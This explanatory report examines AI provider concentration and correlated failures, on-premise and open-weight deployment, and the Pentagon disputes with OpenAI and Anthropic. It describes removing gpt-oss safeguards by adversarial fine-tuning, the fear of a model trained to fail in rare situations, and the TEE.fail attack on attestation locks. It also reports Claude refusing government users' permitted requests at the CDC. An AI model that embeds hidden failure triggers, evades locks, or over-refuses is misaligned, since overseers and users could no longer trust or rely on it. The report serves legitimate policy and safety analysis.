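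It's unclear whether the three outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "compute partners" that it didn't name. Anthropic is plausibly one of them, because it leases all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. But Anthropic has not confirmed a link, and the matching start times are only circumstantial evidence. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault. None of the companies published a detailed explanation, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

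If Anthropic was one of the affected partners, then a customer that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup had a single point of failure, and probably no way to find out beforehand. Using several providers did not fully protect Cursor, a coding tool that had problems that morning and blamed both Grok and Claude. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, notes that Google never reported an official outage, so a Gemini backup would probably have worked. Some Gemini users did report timeouts, though, which may have happened because people who lost their usual chatbot switched to Gemini at the same time. If so, even a working backup can be overloaded when everyone picks the same one.

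The measurement company Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports that American users made about four AI apps and two cloud services between January 2025 and April 2026. It counted a major disruption whenever a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that, by this count, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

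The increase probably overstates how much reliability fell. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. It had almost no reports until mid-2025, so its median over the whole period is low, and its growth alone would push more days over the threshold. ChatGPT accounted for only two of the days, and its median was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

AI services can also fail when the cloud services they run on fail. Ookla points to two cloud outages in 2025, when an Amazon database service failed on 20 October and Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic, failed nine days later. Its lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, calls AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone" in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), because customers take on both the cloud's risk and the AI provider's own. For example, if the cloud works 99.9% of the time, the provider's software works 99.5% of the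 time, and the two fail independently, the service works about 99.4% of the time.

### Errors that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

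When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the figure would have been 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Suppose a user asks two models and trusts the answer whenever they match. At Helm's rate, this check catches only 40% of the cases in which both are wrong, compared with 67% if the models picked their wrong answers at random.

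Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for customers to find a set of models that are both good and diverse. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

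Two things could make these results look worse than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent human experts would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that are both right count as sharing an error, which would affect the most accurate models most. The results also describe models from 2025 and earlier, although nothing in them suggests that better models' errors will be less alike.

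The researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones for a quarter of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. The bracketed factor in the hospital formula shows how little protection this leaves. Averaging the ratings of $N$ models reduces error as much as averaging

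$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 20 models and $r = 0.65$, that is $20/13.35$, or about 1.5. The true figure is probably higher, because any quirk in the human rating counts as an error that all the models share. But even at $r = 0.3$, twenty models are worth only about three independent ones.

### People rejected everywhere

Shared errors are especially worrying when the same people lose out each time. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. It proposes that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more uniform outcomes. On standard fairness tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, usually more so for individuals than for groups. Results for shared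 foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed and depended heavily on the method of adaptation.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated job market where each firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If all firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms each rank applicants at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, get no interview. When each of the 20 firms picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Using different models helped a lot, but far less than independent judgements would have. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, in which case every firm was right to turn them down.

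Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated this problem. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm may be next on the list when another firm hires from those who remain. They also argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily make a whole group more likely to be shut out. Sharing is worse if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude an entire group, but a mix of algorithms still could.

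The argument works well for jobs, but less well for decisions where the number of people who can succeed isn't fixed. Lenders can approve more or fewer loans, and an online service can ban any number of accounts. If all of them apply the same model with the same cut-off, someone the model wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere, and no other applicant necessarily gains. The same is true of the hospitals, where a patient the model wrongly ranks as low priority gets the same ranking at the next hospital.

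### When a better shared algorithm leads to worse decisions

Monoculture can also hurt the organisations that adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

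An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A private evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in a random order. The algorithm is correct 53% of the time and otherwise random. Each firm's expected gain is then:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
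| Firm uses its own evaluator | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.7 | 63.3 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 63.3. They would have got 63.5 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, who is worth 50 on average. If it uses its own evaluator, it assesses the remaining candidates independently and sometimes finds the best one, whom its rival overlooked, so its hire is worth 52.1 on average. The algorithm improves the first firm's hire by only 1.5, less than the 2.1 that the second firm loses.

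Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, given two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its own second choice. Second, the firm that hires after its rival must do better on average when the rival ranks less accurately. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

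The proof shows that the loss can happen, but not that it is large. In the example it is less than half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm is correct more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one alone. In principle, a provider could combine them into a single shared system that performs at least as well, though they doubt whether this is practical.

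### Warnings from financial regulators

Financial regulators have probably paid more attention to shared AI providers than anyone else. In finance, as Uuk and colleagues note, systemic risk usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures, and banks are closely connected. The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis. Its *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) lists dependence on a few providers and market correlations among AI's main systemic vulnerabilities. If many funds use similar models, the funds may interpret the same news the same way and all sell at once, even if every model is working as intended.

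The warnings have since become more urgent. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the financial sector's reliance on a few technology companies could undermine confidence across the market, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes him calling on firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies." The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) also warns that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers.

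In the hospital example, $p$ was fixed at 1%. With security breaches, concentration can increase $p$ as well as $r$, because attackers choose their targets and gain more by breaking into a provider that more banks depend on. But a large provider can afford much better security than a small bank, and it's hard to say which effect is stronger.

Changes of behaviour after an update get less public attention, but firms that use AI worry about them. The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together industry members and officials to discuss AI in finance. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members describe vendors changing their models at short notice, with little that customers can do about it, and identify this as a possible source of correlated risk. They also warn that agents could cause correlated failures even where firms use different models, because the firms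 may depend on the same services and be open to the same attacks. Updates will probably become more frequent. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank expected in July 2026 that better AI would force financial firms to update their software more often, and that it said the updates themselves could disrupt operations.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The FSB said in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked data, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. The Bank of England's November report describes the British financial system as resilient so far.

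### Central repair and shared weights

The best argument for depending on one provider is that it can repair everyone's system at once. On 3 September, OpenAI put a fix for its routing error in place after about 34 minutes, although ChatGPT had another period of errors later. Suppose that the 1,000 hospitals used such a service, and that an independent hospital would take eight hours to repair its own system. On average, ten hospitals fail each month in either case, so the expected downtime is

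$$10 \times \tfrac{34}{60} \approx 6 \text{ hospital-hours} \quad \text{against} \quad 10 \times 8 = 80 \text{ hospital-hours}.$$

The shared service is much better on average, but its worst month is worse because all 1,000 hospitals can lose the system in the same 34 minutes.

A specialist provider may also fail less often. If independent hospitals each had a 5% chance of failure, the average damage on the squared measure would be about 2,550. This is more than twice the 1,099 for a shared service with $p = 1\%$ and $r = 0.1$, but far below the 10,000 for a perfectly correlated one. A modest amount of correlation can therefore be worth accepting for better reliability.

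Central repair works best for faults that people notice quickly. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a triage model that underestimates how urgently one kind of patient needs care may seem to work well at each hospital. A provider that can see results from all the hospitals is more likely to spot the pattern. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that bias in hiring is easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome. But many hospitals would refuse to share patient data with the provider, and a correction doesn't help patients the model has already misclassified.

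Giving each hospital its own copy of an open-weight model removes the shared provider but keeps the shared weights. Outages become less correlated, unless the hospitals all rent machines from the same cloud company. The copies still make the same errors, and an attacker can download the model and practise attacks on it in private. Switching to another open model may not help much if it comes from the same family. In Kim and colleagues' data, models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors nearly 8 percentage points more often, and two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

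Each hospital with a separate copy also has to install the corrected version itself, and some will do so late. The delay does let hospitals that update early warn the others if the new version behaves badly. A hosted provider can get much of this benefit by sending an update to 1% of its customers first and waiting to see whether problems appear. But when the update fixes a security hole, the other 99% remain exposed during the wait.

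## On-premise installation and the transfer of control to the customer

When a customer installs a model on its own premises, the provider may no longer be able to update the model, withdraw it or see how people use it. The customer gains privacy, continuity and independence. For example, a hospital that runs its own copy keeps its patients' records on its own machines, and no company can take the model away, but the hospital has to install corrections itself.

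Most of what the customer gains from on-premise installation also reduces the provider's oversight. The provider can't leak a hospital's requests if it can't read them, but it also can't notice that a researcher there is asking how to make a virus spread faster. Without the ability to switch the model off, the provider can't cause an outage or stop a customer who misuses the model.

The customer also takes over work that the provider would otherwise do, including patching, monitoring, power, cooling and hardware replacement, according to TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud*. The article recommends on-premise installation for a bank's fraud detection, which uses sensitive records, and for factory cameras that inspect a moving production line, where a few seconds of delay would matter. Companies without the engineers to maintain the machines usually do better with a cloud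 service.

A customer's independence from its provider also declines over time. If the two fall out, the customer can keep running the model it has but will not get newer ones, and a model that was among the best may be well behind within a year.

### Four places to install a model

TechTarget uses "on-premises" for any hardware that a business owns, leases or directly controls, including machines in somebody else's building. The provider's remaining control varies a lot across these settings:

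| Setting | What the provider can see | How updates arrive | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud (machines reserved for one customer) | Whatever the customer lets through | Over the network | Customer, and the provider if it keeps administrator access |
| Customer's data centre | Whatever the customer sends | The customer's staff install them | Customer, and the provider only through a technical lock |
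| Network with no outside connection | Nothing, unless its staff work inside | Somebody carries the files in | Customer |
| Device in the field, such as a drone | Little or nothing during use | When the device reconnects or returns | Customer, for devices it can still reach |

A provider can still have access to a classified network that is cut off from the internet if some of the provider's staff have security clearance and work inside the network. Field devices can also send logs to a central cloud whenever they have a connection, which restores some oversight, though usually to the customer and not to the company that built the model.

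Devices in the field have much less computing power than a data centre. A model the size of Kimi K3, which needs eight or more high-end chips, won't fit in a small drone, so a drone that carries its own model has to use a much smaller one.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on classified networks of the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prohibits three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI relies on the deployment architecture, its own cleared staff and the contract to enforce these limits, and says it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms.

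Its argument about weapons has four steps:

1. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud.
2. OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards there, so it can check for itself that nobody crosses its limits.
3. Fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which OpenAI calls edge deployment.
4. The agreement therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

If the first two steps are accurate, the arrangement is a hosted service with one customer, despite the classified setting. The account is OpenAI's own, though, and does not specify how much of the traffic the company's cleared staff can read.

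### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

The third step is the weakest. The Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on where the computer is. American crews have for years flown armed Reaper drones by satellite from bases thousands of kilometres away. If a hosted model replaced the crew, interpreted the video, chose a target and sent the command to fire, the weapon would be fully autonomous even with no large model on board.

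Distance does cause delay. Suppose the link uses a satellite 36,000 km up. The video travels up and down, and the command does the same on its way back, so the signals alone take about

$$\frac{4 \times 36{,}000 \text{ km}}{300{,}000 \text{ km/s}} \approx 0.5 \text{ seconds.}$$

If the model takes two seconds to answer, bringing the total delay to 2.5 seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres per second will have travelled about 37 metres. A simple tracking program on the drone can compensate for that movement. An incoming missile at 1,000 metres per second will have travelled 2.5 km, so a remote model is useless for shooting it down.

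Jamming is the other obstacle, because an enemy that cuts the link also cuts off the model. This is a major reason armed forces want onboard autonomy. OpenAI's premise therefore holds for weapons that have to react almost instantly or keep working without a connection, but not for a drone that circles for hours over an area where the enemy can't jam it. The largest models don't fit on a small weapon, so a network connection may be the only practical way to use them in one.

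The cloud-only rule still excludes some autonomous weapons entirely, and it lets OpenAI inspect and refuse requests from the others. But inspection protects against misuse only if OpenAI can recognise what a request is for. A request to rank vehicles by how threatening they look is the same whether an analyst or a fire-control program reads the answer.

The contract is also narrower than OpenAI's stated limit. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a senior review for some weapons, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that passed the review could arguably fall outside the clause. OpenAI responds to the worry that the government might later loosen its policies by saying that the contract refers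 to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording dates the Directive but not "Department policy".

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Department added wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The wording covers deliberate surveillance, so it is less clear how it applies to data about Americans that the Department collects while surveilling someone else.

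Cloud hosting probably protects better against mass surveillance than against autonomous weapons. Analysing the records of millions of people takes a very large number of requests, all of which would pass through safeguards that OpenAI runs, whereas a weapon might need only a few. But heavy use wouldn't stand out much in a department this big. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Department's separate platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had more than a million users within two months.

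### Anthropic's access to Claude on military systems

OpenAI said that other laboratories' agreements, unlike its own, relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's arrangement with the Department did, and its details are unusually well documented because of a lawsuit.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed within days.

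The Department's case rested at first on the claim, made in March, that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that it could do neither. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, the company told a federal appeals court that it had no continuing access to Claude once the model was in operational use, and could influence it only beforehand. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic having no "kill switch".

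Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing powerless, since the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the government did not contest the technical account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, treats these points as undisputed:

- Anthropic's role was to supply the model to the Department or its main contractor.
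- After deployment, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model.
- Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't intervene.
- The usage policy was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Claude reached the Department through partners' platforms, and cloud companies helped test each new model before the Department approved it. So a model can run in a cloud without its developer having any control over it. OpenAI's agreement differs because OpenAI runs the safeguards, and cloud-only deployment alone doesn't guarantee that the developer will run them.

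The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude around a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's real-time access was not its true concern.

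Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting a say in operations. According to him, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies asking for any role in approving operations. If such an arrangement existed, it would depend on the Department keeping its promise to call, because the installed model would respond whether or not anyone called.

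### Control through training

After handing over a model, a provider can still influence what the customer gets next. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement. By the summer, the government's case was based on the fear that such a replacement might be "poisoned", or trained to fail when the military needed it.

The customer has some protection against this, because the Department tests each model before using it and can keep the old one if it doesn't trust the new one. But tests cover only a sample of possible situations, so a model trained to misbehave in a rare one could pass. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, accepted that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. She found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier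 than any other "black box" model. She ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful, mainly because the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it and because the company didn't meet the legal definition.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a parallel case under a different law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that limits trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority on the fear that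 Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work the Department considered authorised.

The evidence for that fear is mixed. The California order describes one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. A military user might still care more about whether the model works than about why it refused.

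The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires a risk from "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as including training a model to refuse certain tasks, even for good reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

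The majority's reading puts on-premise providers in a difficult position. A provider that cannot monitor or stop a model in use has to build in its safeguards before delivery, and the court treated doing so as a possible supply chain risk. The same reasoning would seem to apply more strongly to a provider that can change its safeguards during an operation. Yet the Department excluded Anthropic, which could not interrupt its deployed model, and signed an agreement with OpenAI, which says it can interrupt its own. Technical control evidently did not decide the matter. The California court attributed the exclusion to retaliation, while the appeals court pointed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Department considered essential.

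The Department's supporters have a stronger argument in general than in this case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group that backed the government in court, objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, but this is largely a reason to install the model on-premise. An installed model stays the same until the customer replaces it, so the Department can test it at length and find out what it refuses. It can't test a hosted service as reliably, because the service's filters may change overnight.

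Having full control of a model doesn't make it easy for a customer to stop using it. The Department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, while the government's personnel office cut off its staff's access to Claude immediately. Replacing a model inside working military systems probably takes longer than blocking an office tool.

### Technical locks on a customer's machine

A provider could try to keep some control by locking the model. The usual approach combines encrypted weights with attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant party what software is running on it:

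1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, who cannot use them without a key.
2. When the customer's machine starts, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built in.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software, including its safety filters.
4. If they match, the provider sends the key to a protected part of the chip, which decrypts the weights there, out of reach of the customer's administrators.

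The key can also expire. If it must be renewed every 30 days, the provider can withdraw the model within a month by refusing to renew it. The filters can block dangerous requests without anyone outside the building seeing them. For a hospital or a bank, this arrangement could preserve most of the privacy of on-premise installation and some of the safeguards of a hosted service.

The protection is weakest against a customer who has physical access to the machine and the skill to open it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to tap the connection between a processor and its memory and extract secret keys, which let them forge the signed proof. A government that wants the weights might attempt this, though an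 ordinary business has little reason to.

Expiring keys also conflict with the reasons for installing a model on-premise. Somebody has to carry each new key into a network that has no outside connection. A drone that loses its link cannot renew its key and may stop working mid-mission. An army that fears its supplier could shut the model off is unlikely to accept expiring keys, but a provider that issues a permanent key gives up the power to withdraw the model.

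Even a perfect lock can prove only which software is running, not what the customer does with the answers. If the approved filters let a harmful request through, the provider may never learn about it, and so can't use the case to improve the filters the way Anthropic did with its hosted service.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so a customer's machine could in principle run a model while the weights stay encrypted. But the answers come out encrypted too, and whoever holds the key has to decrypt each one. If the provider holds it, the customer again needs a connection to the provider and loses some independence. The method is also at least thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, which rules it out for large language models at present.

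### Security levels and additional sites

Each installation also creates another copy of the weights for somebody to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels according to the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
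| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The security levels apply to a whole system, including its staff and buildings. If a developer protects its own data centre to SL4 but installs the same model at a customer's SL2 site, a criminal syndicate could probably steal the customer's copy. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems.

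Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

If one of the 20 sites is careless and has a 10% chance of theft instead of 1%, the chance that at least one copy is stolen rises to about 26%. Correlation between sites reduces this risk, unlike the risk from outages. If each site had a 1% chance and a thief could break into either all of them or none, the chance of any theft would stay at 1%. Losing all 20 copies would do little more damage than losing one, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's controls and pass it on, much as if the developer had published it.

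Large models take time to steal. Copying Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. If a site limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying the model would take two weeks, which would give staff a chance to notice. The provider can impose such a limit in its own data centre but has to trust customers to do it in theirs. Devices in the field are the hardest to protect, since an enemy that recovers a crashed drone has plenty of time to take it apart.

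Some customers have better security than the developer. A military network, for example, may well be harder to break into than an AI company's offices. The customer's security makes the extra copy less dangerous, but it doesn't protect the copies the developer keeps.

### Two breaches of Microsoft software

Microsoft sells some products both as software that customers run on their own servers and as hosted services, and attackers have broken into both versions.

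In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, which organisations run on their own machines to share documents. Microsoft's hosted version, SharePoint Online, was not vulnerable. Microsoft had already released fixes for closely related flaws that month, but attackers bypassed them, and the company had to issue emergency updates. Eye Security, a Dutch firm, found more than 400 compromised systems. Installing the update wasn't always enough, because the attackers had stolen cryptographic keys that let them return afterwards, so each customer also had to replace its own keys.

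In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China used a stolen signing key to break into email hosted by Microsoft. The key let the group forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems made it work for organisations' accounts too. The group read mail at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, which noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

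The SharePoint attacks hit far more organisations, but comparing the number of victims understates the risk of the hosted service. The attackers in 2023 seem to have chosen their targets carefully, and they could have used the same key to open many more mailboxes. But Microsoft could block the stolen key centrally for everyone. The SharePoint customers depended on hundreds of separate administrators, so those whose administrators acted slowly stayed exposed for longer.

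The SharePoint customers shared the same flaws, as hospitals with separate copies of one AI model do, so one method of attack worked on all of them. A theft of model weights would be harder to repair than either Microsoft breach, because an organisation can replace a stolen key but cannot disable a thief's copy of the weights.

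## Open weights and irreversible release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy without having to steal it. For most models this does far more good than harm, because companies can run them cheaply and researchers can study how they work inside. The dispute is about models capable enough to help somebody cause a disaster, because developers can't take the weights back once they're published.

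### The argument against release

The argument against publishing such a model has five premises:

1. The model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon.
2. People can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. Enough people who want to cause harm can run it.
5. Defenders can't adapt before those people act.

If all five are true of a model, publishing it leads to serious harm that its developer can no longer prevent, but the argument fails for that model if any one is false.

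The third premise is the most secure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer and the sites that distribute its model can stop offering it for download, but they can't revoke the copies people already have, and users can keep sharing those.

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one, so waiting keeps both options open. How much that is worth depends on what the developer would learn in the meantime. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100 over the year before better ones replace it, and has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. Publishing it now is worth

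$$100 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50.$$

A three-month delay costs a quarter of the benefits. If tests during the delay are certain to reveal any danger, the developer publishes only in the 95% of cases where the model is safe, which is worth $0.95 \times 75 \approx 71$. Waiting is clearly better. But if the tests catch the danger only half the time, waiting is worth

$$0.975 \times 75 - 0.025 \times 1{,}000 \approx 48,$$

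slightly less than publishing at once. Irreversibility is a good reason to delay only if the developer has a good way to find out more. Hosting the model first is one such way, because the provider can see how people try to misuse it.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to estimate danger mainly by checking how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are little help in estimating how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model by modifying it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

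OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own training tools to produce a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, so the second premise holds for that model. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

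The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The specially trained version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. For one of these tests, biologists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. Both the original and the trained gpt-oss did better on it than the rival open models. On another test of finding mistakes in procedures, even the trained version scored below human experts. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about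 as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. The training used 264 practice challenges of the kind found in security competitions, and every version still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

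OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models. Its researchers trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, then compared it with rival open models that they hadn't trained this way. Those models were probably more dangerous than they looked, so the comparison probably overstated the added risk somewhat. But the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a patient attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

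The results are for a 2025 model, and today's open models are much stronger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile training before release. For most newer models, the public has to rely on outsiders who test the published version, as CAISI and SaferAI did with GLM-5.2.

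### Marginal risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models because it wanted to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it, and found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left some of the steps incomplete. One of their own examples, from February 2024, is the use of open models to search software for flaws:

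| Step | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools that do this, and need only one flaw, while defenders must cover all of them |
| 3. Existing defences | Companies use several layers of protection, scan their own software first and pay outsiders to report flaws |
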